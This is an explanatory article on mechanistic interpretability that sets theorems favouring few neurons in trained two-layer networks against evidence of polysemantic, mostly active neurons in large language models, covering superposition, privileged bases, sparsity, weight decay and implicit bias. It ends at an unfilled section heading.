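# Why theory predicts few neurons in trained networks while large models have polysemantic ones

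## The conflict between theory and observation, and its terms

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units called neurons. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights, step by step until its outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody chooses what the individual neurons end up doing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by studying the internal computations of trained networks. They need a unit for describing these computations, and the neuron is the obvious candidate. If every neuron represented one recognisable property of the input, a researcher could understand a network by labelling its neurons one at a time.

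According to theorems about networks with a single hidden layer, common training methods favour functions built from few neurons, which suggests that neurons are natural units. Inspection of large language models suggests the opposite. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that neurons matching one clean property of the input seem to be rare in such models, and that neurons often react to several unrelated properties.

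### Neurons, layers and the transformer's feed-forward block

A neuron takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ. Most of the theory uses the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. A hidden layer is a set of neurons that all receive the same input. A two-layer network has one hidden layer (the name counts the layers of weights) and computes

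f(x) = Σₖ vₖ σ(wₖ · x)

where wₖ holds the input weights of neuron k, wₖ · x is the weighted sum, and vₖ is the neuron's output weight. With several outputs, vₖ is a list with one entry per output. Usually a constant, the bias, also sits inside σ. Appending a fixed 1 to x has the same effect, so the short formula loses nothing.

One function can have many such descriptions. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) uses the target 0.2 ReLU(x − 1/3) + 0.2 ReLU(−x − 1/3), which is flat in the middle and rises on both sides. A network with a thousand neurons can compute this function exactly with two of them and leave the rest at zero, or it can use all thousand. Both solutions fit the data equally well. A training algorithm's tendency to find some of the solutions that fit rather than others is called its implicit bias.

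*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) explains that reordering the neurons in a ReLU layer doesn't change the function it computes, and neither does multiplying one neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number. Neurons whose input weights point in the same direction therefore add up to a single neuron, so it makes sense to count the neurons in use by counting distinct directions.

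The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, contains many networks of this kind. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each, the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. Attention blocks move information between tokens, while feed-forward blocks, also called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), work on each token separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the standard feed-forward block as W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the token's vector. Row k of W₁ is wₖ in the formula above and column k of W₂ is vₖ, so the block is a two-layer network with a vector output.

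The match is good but incomplete. A transformer stacks many such blocks, with attention in between, and all the blocks are trained together. Most recent models also use a gated block, in which a neuron's activation (the number it passes on) is the product of two weighted sums, only one of which goes through σ. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 2,048 entries in each token's vector and 5,632 neurons in each gated block.

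### Polysemanticity and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or uses, such as "text is in French". A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if changing its activation also alters the behaviour tied to each feature.

The weak point in these definitions is the word "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions and did not commit to any. The choice affects whether a neuron counts as polysemantic. For example, a neuron that fires on chess moves and British postcodes looks polysemantic if those are separate features, but not if the feature is a letter next to a digit, which both contain.

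Superposition is different from polysemanticity, though the two terms are often used together. Suppose each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the layer's activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. A layer in superposition represents more than m features, so some of their directions overlap, and reading one feature also picks up a little of the others.

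Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, add the condition that a single decoder must recover the value of every feature to within a set tolerance. Their smallest example stores two on-off features in one number, h = f₁ − f₂. The decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), and it is wrong only when both features are on. If each is on for 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are on for one input in 10,000.

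Superposition thus concerns feature directions, while polysemanticity concerns neurons. When a layer holds more features than it has neurons, some neuron must take part in more than one feature, so superposition implies polysemanticity. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition, as a rotation in two dimensions shows.

Take two features and two neurons. In the simplest arrangement neuron 1 carries f₁ and neuron 2 carries f₂. Now turn this code by 45 degrees:

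h₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

h₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2

Each neuron's value now depends on both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But there are only two features in two dimensions, and their directions, (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other. Adding the two values and dividing by √2 gives exactly f₁, and subtracting h₁ from h₂ and dividing by √2 gives exactly f₂. Shi and colleagues use this case to argue that superposition has to be defined on directions, because whether a neuron looks polysemantic depends on the coordinate system. Finding a polysemantic neuron isn't enough to tell whether the layer has more features than dimensions or has only stored its features along directions that don't line up with the neurons.

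### Why a nonlinearity makes the neuron axes matter

In a purely linear layer, the choice of coordinates is arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can apply any invertible matrix M to a word embedding (the vector that stands for a word) and M⁻¹ to the weights that read it without changing what the model computes. The coordinates can be entirely different afterwards, so it is pointless to ask what a single one means.

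An elementwise nonlinearity, which acts on each coordinate separately, removes this freedom. Suppose a ReLU follows the rotated code above. The input f = (1, 1) gives h = (0, √2), which the ReLU leaves unchanged. The input f = (0, 2) gives h = (−√2, √2), which the ReLU also turns into (0, √2). The two inputs become the same vector, so no later layer can separate them. In the unrotated code, the ReLU changes neither input, so they remain distinct.

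A bias large enough to keep both sums positive lets the rotated code through intact, though the neurons then do nothing nonlinear. So the ReLU allows mixed codes, but they can't replace aligned ones without some loss.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which changes of coordinates can pass through an activation function σ. They looked for matrices A such that applying A before σ always equals applying some matrix B after it. If σ does nothing, every invertible matrix qualifies. For ReLU, only reorderings combined with positive rescalings do. They then took a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy, transformed one layer's weights, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Random rotations reduced accuracy significantly more than random reorderings with rescaling. Similarly,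 according to *GaugeQuant* (2026), the weights on either side can fully absorb a rotation inside a transformer's attention head, but not one inside its MLP.

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the optimiser treats differently from other directions. The hidden layer of an MLP has one because of the nonlinearity σ. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity and should have no privileged basis, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found one in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. In a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model, a few dozen of the 1,280 coordinates carried extreme values. A measure of heavy tails that should equal 3 in an arbitrary basis was far higher, and fell to almost exactly 3 when they rotated the activations at random. They ruled out normalisation and rounding errors as causes and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam,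 a widely used optimiser that rescales the update of every weight separately. The post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* explains why Adam is a plausible cause. If a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards, plain stochastic gradient descent produces the same model as it would have without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one.

A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons, but Elhage and colleagues stress that features often don't.

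### Three kinds of sparsity

"Few neurons" can mean three things, and the literature uses "sparse" for all of them. Neuron sparsity means that only a few distinct neurons in a layer have non-zero weights. Activation sparsity means that only a few neurons fire on any one input, though every neuron may fire on some input. Circuit sparsity means that only a few neurons are needed to reproduce the model's behaviour on one task. Three networks with four neurons each illustrate how a network can have one kind of sparsity without another.

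| Network and task | Neuron sparsity | Activation sparsity | Circuit sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: each neuron fires on a different one of four inputs; the task covers all four | No, four in use | Yes, one fires at a time | No, the task needs all four |
| B: all four fire on every input, each feeding its own output; the task reads one output | No, four in use | No, four fire at a time | Yes, the task needs one |
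| C: one neuron has non-zero weights and fires on every input | Yes, one in use | Yes, at most one can fire | Yes, at most one can matter |

Neuron sparsity is the strongest of the three and implies the other two, since a neuron with no weights can't fire or affect the output. Network C has activation and circuit sparsity only because three of its neurons do nothing. But evidence for activation or circuit sparsity is not evidence for neuron sparsity.

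Real models include cases like both A and B. In the model that Cetin and colleagues trained with ReLU, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in a block fired on a given token. A mild penalty on the activations reduced this to 29. It also seemed to move the model towards neuron sparsity, because more than 30% of the neurons went dead, meaning that they did not fire once in a training step of about a million tokens. However, when the researchers repeatedly moved the dead neurons' weights back towards random values during training, nearly all the neurons stayed alive, the count per token remained at 29, and task accuracy did not fall. This model was a large-scale version of network A, with strong activation sparsity and almost every neuron in use. High activation sparsity also occurs in released models. *BitSparse* (2026) found that about 93% of the feed-forward activations in Nemotron-H-8B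 were zero.

Many current models replace ReLU with smoother functions that almost never output an exact zero. In Cetin and colleagues' comparison, one such function, SiLU, left all 5,632 neurons active on every token. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, note that methods relying on exact zeros do not carry over directly to such models. Circuit sparsity can still hold in these models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B, which uses SiLU, makes verbs agree with their subjects. When they fixed all but about 200 MLP neurons at their average activations, counting a neuron separately at each token position, the model's preference for the right verb form barely changed, which is closer to network B.

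### The inference behind the puzzle

The expectation that neurons should be readable rests on an argument in three steps:

1. Training favours few neurons. Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, for example, proved that in very wide two-layer networks, noisy gradient descent with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) leaves the neurons pointing in a finite number of directions, which the training data limit.
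2. So the neuron axes are special. A count of neurons depends on the coordinates, and a rotation that mixes two neurons into many raises it. A training method that keeps the count low is therefore treating the neuron axes differently from other directions.
3. So each neuron should carry one feature. If the axes are special and the network uses few of them, the natural guess is that each one in use has a single job.

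The first step is about neuron sparsity, so the activation and circuit sparsity of language models cannot confirm it. The second step has support independent of the first, because the nonlinearity already singles out the neuron axes. Godfrey and colleagues found some evidence of this in image classifiers. In a standard ResNet-50, single neurons were easier to interpret than rotated combinations of neurons, and the advantage disappeared in networks without an activation function at the same point. The third step is the least secure, because a low neuron count does not determine how many features each neuron represents, and a network with too few neurons might well use one neuron for several features.

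Four compatible explanations could account for the conflict. The theory may be misapplied, because its theorems limit the number of neurons, not the number of features per neuron. The models may have too few neurons for each feature to have its own, so features must share neurons in superposition. Sharing may also do little harm, because features that seldom occur together in the data seldom interfere with each other on a shared neuron. Finally, training may differ from the theorems' assumptions about the starting weights, the optimiser and the length of the run, in which case the preference for few neurons may never take full effect in a large model.

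## Why training a two-layer network favours few neurons

Training can lead a two-layer network to few neurons in two ways. The first is to keep the weights small, either with weight decay or as a side effect of training a classifier for a very long time. This amounts to penalizing each neuron in proportion to its strength, and the solution with the smallest total penalty often uses few neurons. The second is to start from tiny weights, so that the neurons turn towards a few common directions before they noticeably affect the output. The two ways rest on different assumptions and can produce different networks.

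### How weight decay becomes a charge on neurons

Weight decay adds a penalty on the squared weights to the training loss. For a network f(x) = Σₖ vₖ σ(wₖ · x) with one output, the penalty is

(λ/2) Σₖ (vₖ² + ‖wₖ‖²)

where ‖wₖ‖ is the length of neuron k's list of input weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At first sight this should spread the work over many neurons, since two weights of 1 cost less than a single weight of 2.

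The rescaling symmetry of ReLU reverses this. Moving a positive factor from a neuron's input weights to its output weight changes the penalty but not the loss. For example, a neuron with a single input weight of 4 and an output weight of 1 has a penalty, leaving out λ, of ½(16 + 1) = 8.5. Halving the input weight and doubling the output weight lowers it to ½(4 + 4) = 4. This is the lowest penalty any rescaling can give, because the sum of two positive numbers with a fixed product is smallest when they are equal. In general, the lowest-penalty version of a neuron has |v| = ‖w‖, and its penalty is the product |v|·‖w‖.

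Gradient training reaches this balance without any special step. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the gradient of the loss changes v² and ‖w‖² at the same rate, so without weight decay their difference stays constant. With weight decay, the difference shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt), where t is the training time.

Once the neurons are balanced, the penalty is λ Σₖ |vₖ|·‖wₖ‖. It helps to describe each neuron by a direction uₖ of length 1 and a strength aₖ = vₖ‖wₖ‖. The network is then f(x) = Σₖ aₖ σ(uₖ · x) and the penalty is λ Σₖ |aₖ|. A penalty on the sum of absolute values is an L1 penalty, which statisticians use to pick out a few useful variables from many. (With several outputs, the length of the neuron's output vector takes the place of |vₖ|.)

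A small case shows the difference between absolute values and squares. Suppose a network has one training example, x = (3, 4), with target 10, and three neurons with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Their activations on x are 3, 4 and 5. Both of the following solutions produce 10.

| Solution | Strengths | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 0, 0, 2 | 2 | 4 |
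| All three neurons | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 2.4 | 2 |

The one-neuron solution has the lowest possible sum of absolute values, and the three-neuron solution has the lowest possible sum of squares. Every unit of strength adds the same amount to the L1 penalty, so that penalty is smallest when all the strength is in the neuron that responds most. The squared penalty grows faster as more strength goes to the same neuron, so using the weaker neurons as well reduces it.

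The same argument applies with many examples. Making a neuron slightly stronger lowers the loss but adds λ to the penalty per unit of strength. At an optimum, these two effects cancel for every neuron in use, and no unused direction would lower the loss by more than λ per unit. This reduction varies by direction, so usually only a few directions reach λ. But many directions can tie, and then an optimal network may use many neurons.

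The squared penalty applies when only the output weights are trained, because the input weights keep their random starting values and no rescaling can take place. Bach and Chizat (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks*, explain that such a network is a linear model whose variables are the activations of random neurons. As the number of neurons grows, it becomes a kernel method, which predicts by adding up a new input's weighted similarities to the training examples. The similarity of two inputs is the product of a neuron's activations on them, averaged over the random neurons. This model does not tend towards sparsity, although it has the same architecture as a network with both layers trained and may fit the same data.

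### The variation norm

The variation norm of a function is the smallest total strength Σ|aₖ| among all networks of unit-length neurons that compute it. For infinitely wide networks, the sum becomes an integral over all directions. The norm doesn't depend on which network computes the function.

The earlier example, 0.2 ReLU(x − 1/3) + 0.2 ReLU(−x − 1/3), has two neurons with input weights (1, −1/3) and (−1, −1/3), counting the bias as a weight. Both vectors have length √(10/9) ≈ 1.05, so the variation norm is 2 × 0.2 × 1.05 ≈ 0.42. The norm is still 0.42 if each neuron is split into 500 weaker copies, making a thousand neurons in total. The norm does not limit the number of duplicates, which is another reason to count distinct directions.

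Parhi and Ongie (2026) write in *A Function-Space Tour of Data Science* that training a two-layer network with weight decay is equivalent to searching a space of functions for the one that minimises the loss plus λ times its variation norm. In the function problem, an unsquared norm on the function replaces the squared penalty on the weights.

Training only the output layer leads to a different norm, the kernel norm. Bach and Chizat write both norms in the same form. Let a(u) be the strength assigned to direction u, so that f(x) is the average of a(u) σ(u · x) over all directions. The variation norm is the smallest possible average of |a(u)|, and the squared kernel norm is the smallest possible average of a(u)². Suppose all the strength sits in a small fraction ε of the directions, where a(u) is about 1/ε. The average of |a(u)| is then about 1 however small ε is, but the average of a(u)²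 is about 1/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

So a single neuron has a finite variation norm and an infinite kernel norm. Bach and Chizat add that the kernel norm is infinite for any function with fewer than about d/2 derivatives, where d is the number of inputs. A ReLU neuron has too few because of its kink. A kernel method can efficiently learn only smooth mixtures of infinitely many neurons.

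### How many neurons an optimal network needs

Even when the search covers infinitely wide networks, the best solution can have finitely many neurons. *Understanding Neural Networks with Reproducing Kernel Banach Spaces* (Bartolucci, De Vito and colleagues, 2021) proves this with a representer theorem, a theorem about the form that solutions to a learning problem can take. Suppose there are N training examples, and the loss is convex in the prediction and grows without bound as the prediction goes to infinity. Then at least one minimiser of the loss plus the variation norm has at most N neurons.

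The loss depends on the network only through its N predictions, so every network corresponds to a point in N-dimensional space. Each single neuron of strength R or −R gives one such point, and networks with total strength R or less fill the convex region that these points span. An optimal network lies on the boundary of its region, because otherwise a smaller total strength would give the same predictions. Every boundary point lies on a flat face with at most N − 1 dimensions, and any point on such a face is a mixture of at most N corners. Each corner is a single neuron, so N neurons are enough to match an optimal network's predictions.

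Bartolucci and colleagues' theorem states that a solution with at most N neurons exists, but it doesn't rule out equally good solutions with far more neurons or determine which solution gradient descent reaches. The corresponding theorem for kernel methods is stronger because it gives a formula for the only minimiser, with one term for each training example. Bartolucci and colleagues note that their theorem, unlike the kernel version, has no immediate computational consequences. Their bound on the number of neurons is also trivial for a layer with fewer neurons than training examples.

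### Penalising the biases removes the ties

In a network with a single input, a ReLU neuron with input weight w and bias b has a kink at x = −b/w, where the slope of its output changes. Counting distinct neurons therefore means counting kinks.

ReLU(x) fits the four data points (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2) with one kink at 0, where the slope rises from 0 to 1. A function with kinks at −½ and ½, each raising the slope by ½, also fits them. So does a curve that is flat up to −1, follows (x + 1)²/4 from −1 to 1 and continues as a straight line, which amounts to infinitely many tiny kinks. If weight decay leaves out the biases, the penalty on a function is its total change of slope. This is 1 for all three functions, so all three are optimal.

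Boursier and Flammarion (2023), in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity*, showed that including the biases in the penalty multiplies each change of slope by √(1 + x²), where x is the position of the kink. (They allow the network to add a straight line without penalty, which simplifies the mathematics.) In the example, the penalty is still 1 for ReLU(x), but it is now √1.25 ≈ 1.12 for the function with two kinks and also above 1 for the smooth curve. Because √(1 + x²) curves upwards, merging two kinks into one at their average position always lowers the penalty.

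Boursier and Flammarion proved that, among the functions that fit n data points exactly, the one with the smallest parameter norm is unique and has at most n − 1 kinks. It also has the fewest kinks of all the functions that fit, provided that the line joining neighbouring data points doesn't keep bending in the same direction over six or more consecutive points. They give a counterexample to show that this second result can fail without the condition. They needed no such condition for classification with a single input.

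They also trained a network with 200 hidden neurons, with and without the biases in the penalty. With the biases included, the learned function had two kinks, the fewest that fit the data. Many neurons could still have non-zero weights, but those weights lined up in a few directions. Without the biases, the neurons' kinks were scattered, and the function was almost smooth where the sparse solution has a corner. When the initial weights were small, however, both methods gave sparse functions. Boursier and Flammarion attribute this to gradient descent, which treats biases like any other weights and so limits them even when the explicit penalty doesn't.

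All of these results are for networks with one input. Boursier and Flammarion expect that the function with the smallest norm will be very hard to describe when there are several inputs. They also warn that gradient descent without an explicit penalty doesn't always find the function with the smallest norm. Other researchers have proved that, in some regression problems, it finds the function with the fewest neurons even when a different function has the smallest norm.

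### Classifiers trained without weight decay

Training can favour a small variation norm even without weight decay. For a classifier that predicts labels y = +1 and y = −1 from the sign of f(x), the margin is the smallest value of y·f(x) over the training examples. If the margin is positive, every example is classified correctly. The usual logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))), never reaches zero, so even then larger outputs reduce the loss and the weights keep growing.

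Late in training, the examples with the smallest y·f(x) dominate the loss. An example at 5 contributes about 150 times as much as one at 10. Training therefore mostly raises the smallest value, called the margin. Scaling up all the weights together also raises the margin, so it is more useful to compare functions by their margin relative to the size of their weights. For balanced neurons, this size is the total strength that defines the variation norm.

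Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, turned this into a theorem. They let the number of neurons go to infinity and trained both layers by gradient flow on the logistic loss, without weight decay. After rescaling to a fixed size, the network approaches the function with the largest margin among all functions whose variation norm is at most 1. This holds even though the training problem is non-convex and could in principle have poor stopping points. The assumptions are substantial:

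- Multiplying all of a neuron's weights by r must multiply its output by r². ReLU neurons with trained input and output weights meet this condition.
- The initial neurons must cover every direction. A Gaussian distribution does so in the limit of infinite width. If all neurons start at the same point, they stay together, and the result is usually not optimal.
- The distribution of neuron directions must settle down during training, as must the relative weight of each example in the gradient. Chizat and Bach assume both and leave the proof open.
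- The activation function must be smooth. This admits the squared ReLU but excludes the plain ReLU, for which they have only a partial result. It applies to a continuous distribution of inputs instead of a finite training set, requires a particular initialisation, and needs a further assumption that they call arguably too strong.

The theorem also gives no estimate of how long training takes or how many neurons are enough to come close to the limit.

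A related proof in Bach and Chizat's review shows why the initial neurons need to cover every direction. Suppose training has settled on a solution, but neurons in some unused direction would still improve it. If the initial neurons covered every direction, a few weak neurons remain near the unused one, and their combined strength grows exponentially, so training had not settled. With a finite number of neurons, there may be none near that direction, and the argument fails.

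Chizat and Bach proved a convergence rate in a simpler setting, where each neuron keeps its initial direction and only the overall size r of its weights changes. Its contribution to the output is then proportional to r². With suitable step sizes, training approaches the largest margin for a fixed sum of r², at a rate of about log(t)/√t after t steps. The L1 form therefore comes from multiplying two trained quantities and doesn't require neurons to turn. But with fixed directions, a network may need a huge number of neurons to approximate a function that a few neurons that can turn could represent.

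Their experiments compared training both layers with training only the output layer, in ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units. The inputs formed clusters on a two-dimensional grid, and each cluster received a random class. With d = 2, training both layers produced class boundaries made of straight pieces with corners, like those of a network with few neurons. Training only the output layer produced smooth, curved boundaries.

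For the higher-dimensional tests, they used nine clusters and added coordinates of random noise that carried no information about the class. At d = 15, training both layers gave a lower test error, averaged over 20 runs. Training both layers also did better when they used 256 training examples and varied the number of noise coordinates. This fits their bound on the test error. When the classes are well separated in a few dimensions, the bound for the variation norm depends mainly on those dimensions, while the bound for the kernel norm depends on all d dimensions.

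These experiments support the theorem for plain ReLU networks of finite width, which the proof doesn't cover. However, they measure corners, margins and test errors, not the number of distinct neurons in use. Inferring few neurons from the variation norm still relies on the L1 penalty, and Bach and Chizat say only that the optimal solution will "often" have finitely many directions.

In their review, Bach and Chizat generated data with a small "teacher" network of four ReLU neurons and trained wider "student" networks on it, using the squared error on fresh examples. In students with 100 or 1,000 neurons, all the neurons converged to those of the teacher. A student with 20 neurons also reached the optimum, but one with five could miss it, even though four are enough to match the teacher. In 100 dimensions with a teacher of ten neurons, the success rate also rose quickly with the student's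 width. Extra neurons therefore helped training find a solution with few directions. This was a favourable case, because the target itself consisted of a few neurons.

### Small initial weights and early alignment

The other route to few neurons depends on the start of training. When all weights are close to zero, so is the network's output on every example. The error on each example then hardly depends on the neurons, so each neuron changes as if the others weren't there.

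*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) compares how fast a small neuron turns with how fast it grows. A ReLU neuron's turning speed doesn't depend on the size of its weights, but its growth speed is proportional to that size. A tiny neuron can therefore turn a long way while it stays tiny. If its size starts at one millionth and grows exponentially at a rate of 1 per unit of time, it takes about 14 units of time to reach size 1, which is plenty of time to settle into a direction. A smaller starting size gives it even more time.

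The direction it finds depends on the data. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2021) derives this direction for a simple case. The network uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The paper assumes that a straight boundary can separate the two classes and that the data are symmetric, so that for every input x the training set also contains −x with the opposite label. The equations for early training then become linear, and their solution grows fastest along the average of y·x over the training examples, where y is the label of x. Every neuron ends up close to this direction with a positive output weight or close to its opposite with a negative one.

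From then on, the whole network behaves almost exactly like a network with two neurons, whatever its width. Lyu and colleagues proved that, if a linear classifier fits the data and the initial weights are small enough, the network converges to the linear classifier with the largest margin. For a network with m neurons, this happens with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(m−1)) over the random initialisation. They call this convergence an extreme form of simplicity bias, the tendency of gradient descent to learn simple functions first.

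More complex tasks need more than two directions. Kunin and colleagues describe how a network adds them with an approximation that they call Alternating Gradient Flows. It divides the neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are close to zero, and active ones. At the start all are dormant, and training then repeats a cycle:

1. Each dormant neuron turns, independently of the others, towards a direction in which its output correlates most strongly with the remaining error.
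2. The neuron that has built up the most growth becomes active. This is often the one with the strongest correlation, but a larger initial size also helps.
3. The active neurons adjust together until they reach a minimum of the loss. This leaves a new error for the dormant neurons to respond to.

The loss falls in steps, staying flat while the weights of dormant neurons change direction and dropping when one of these neurons becomes active. The process ends when the active neurons reach a minimum that the dormant ones can't improve on, or when no dormant neurons remain. If it ends early, the network uses only part of its width and the other neurons stay near zero, even without a penalty on the weights.

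Kunin and colleagues proved that this description becomes exact for diagonal linear networks as the initial weights shrink to zero. In these very simple models, each neuron handles a single input variable. There is no general proof for two-layer networks. For fully connected linear networks, they offer a conjecture, supported by simulations, in which directions in the hidden layer switch on one after another. They use directions instead of neurons because the coordinates of a linear layer are arbitrary. The resulting preference for few dimensions does not single out any neurons.

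Their nonlinear example is addition modulo p, where numbers wrap around after p − 1 as hours do on a clock. The network squares each neuron's weighted sum instead of applying ReLU. It represents each number by a shifted copy of one fixed pattern, and the natural features of the task are the frequencies of the waves in this pattern. In a test with p = 20 and 18 neurons, the pattern contained three frequencies, and the network learned them one at a time, from strongest to weakest.

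Each neuron specialised in one frequency, but a neuron could not represent a frequency alone. The neurons formed groups, with the waves in each group shifted by different amounts. In the analysis, a group of six can reach the lowest possible loss for its frequency. Training from small weights gave monosemantic neurons in this task, but several for each feature.

Kunin and colleagues point out that the loss in practice doesn't always fall in visible steps, and that their framework covers only two-layer networks.

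### Few directions, low rank and the largest margin

In *Implicit Bias in Leaky ReLU Networks Trained on High-Dimensional Data*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2022) found a similar collapse when they assumed that the training inputs are almost perpendicular to one another, rather than symmetric. For random Gaussian inputs, this requires the number of dimensions to exceed roughly the square of the number of examples. They trained only the input weights and fixed each output weight at one of two values, equal in size and opposite in sign.

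Under gradient flow, from any initialisation, the network approaches a state in which all neurons with a positive output weight have identical input weights, and so do all neurons with a negative one. The matrix of input weights then has rank at most 2. No neuron switches off, however. In a companion result for ordinary gradient descent on a smoothed leaky ReLU, Frei and colleagues proved that every neuron's weights keep growing. The final network under gradient flow therefore still has m neurons with non-zero weights, but their input weights point in at most two distinct directions.

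The collapse can also do harm, because the resulting boundary between the classes is always straight. Frei and colleagues describe a noisy version of the exclusive-or problem, in which no straight boundary does better than chance. If the number of dimensions is high enough, the network fits all the training examples but still has a test error of 50%.

For gradient descent in finite time, they measured the stable rank, which is the sum of the squares of a matrix's singular values divided by the largest of those squares. It is close to 1 when one direction dominates. They proved that, with small initial weights, the stable rank stays below a constant from the first step onwards, whatever the network's width. They also tested a case the theorem doesn't cover, a 512-neuron ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. With the default initialisation, the stable rank never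 fell below 74.0 in a million steps. With initial weights 50 times smaller, it dropped to 3.25, and the training and test accuracy were essentially the same as with the default.

A low stable rank is weaker evidence than a low neuron count, because hundreds of neurons can point in different directions within a two-dimensional plane. The CIFAR-10 result shows that small initial weights confine the neurons to a low-dimensional subspace, but not that the neurons merge into a few.

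Early alignment can also prevent training from reaching the largest margin. Lyu and colleagues took an arbitrary linearly separable dataset and added three positive examples. One lies far out in the direction of the best linear classifier, and the other two lie far to either side, only just within the positive class. A classifier with a bent boundary then has a larger margin than any linear one. But with small enough initial weights, gradient flow is very likely to converge to a function that a single leaky ReLU neuron can compute, which has a straight boundary.

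This is consistent with Chizat and Bach's theorem because the two results take different limits. Chizat and Bach start with infinitely many neurons covering every direction, so there are always some in directions that could still improve the margin. Lyu and colleagues fix the number of neurons and make the initial weights very small, so the neurons line up before the margin affects training. In their example, the trained network uses fewer directions than the largest-margin solution needs.

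## What neurons in large models respond to

If the argument from few neurons to readable neurons carries over from two-layer networks to large models, a trained language model should meet four predictions:

1. Few neurons are in use. Most neurons in a layer are dead or point in the same direction as others.
2. The neuron axes are special. Describing what a layer does takes fewer neurons than it takes coordinates of another kind.
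3. Independent training runs find the same neurons. If the data single out a small set of directions, a different random start should lead to roughly the same set.
4. Each neuron has one meaning.

No theorem covers a whole transformer, so a failed prediction counts against carrying the theory over to large models and not against the proofs.

### How many neurons are in use

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, counted the dead neurons in OPT, a family of ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of encyclopaedia articles, computer code, legal texts and other material, and called a neuron dead if it never fired. Larger models had more dead neurons. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead. These layers were all in the first half of the network, and practically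 every neuron in the second half fired at some point.

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly handle simple patterns, such as particular words, and that a wide layer has more neurons than it needs for these. Later layers handle far more concepts than they have neurons. Some of the "dead" neurons may also respond to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens.

Newer counts of dead neurons are mostly much lower. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, examined the first, middle and last blocks of models released between 2022 and 2024, using text from five question-answering and classification datasets. For models with the smoother activation functions GELU and SiLU, they counted a neuron as dead if its activation always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1.

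| Model | Activation function | Dead in first block | Dead in middle block | Dead in last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary because a neuron's effect also depends on its output weights. Sampling three blocks per model can also miss a layer with many dead neurons. Still, nearly every neuron that Singh and Sajjad examined in Llama, Mistral and Qwen was in use.

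A large model can have high activation sparsity and still use most of its neurons. *BitSparse* reports that the share of zero activations in a 162-million-parameter model rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%, so training made the neurons more selective. But different neurons are inactive on different inputs. *Sharing Matters* (2024) reports that, in a test of factual knowledge, fewer than 10% of the neurons that were inactive on an example stayed inactive on all examples. Cetin and colleagues found that a stronger activation penalty produced more dead neurons, but standard training has no such penalty.

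Live neurons could still be copies of one another, and the theory counts distinct directions, so copies would count only once. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared the weights of neurons in two sizes of GPT-2 and in another small model, Pythia-160M, in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They found very few literal duplicates, but many neurons fired on the same inputs, including 105 that respond to the start of a text.

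Gurnee and colleagues lean towards two explanations for the apparently duplicate neurons. The neurons may share a common feature but differ in rarer ones, or they may make independent errors that partly cancel out. Because so few neurons have matching weights, they prefer these to a third explanation, that spreading a computation over several neurons reduces the weight decay penalty. For ReLU neurons it doesn't, because splitting a balanced neuron into two weaker copies leaves the total penalty unchanged. This is only approximately true for GELU, which GPT-2 uses.

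So the first prediction largely fails. Some models have many dead neurons in their early layers, but otherwise the models in these studies use nearly all their neurons, and few of the neurons checked were duplicates.

### Whether the neuron axes are special

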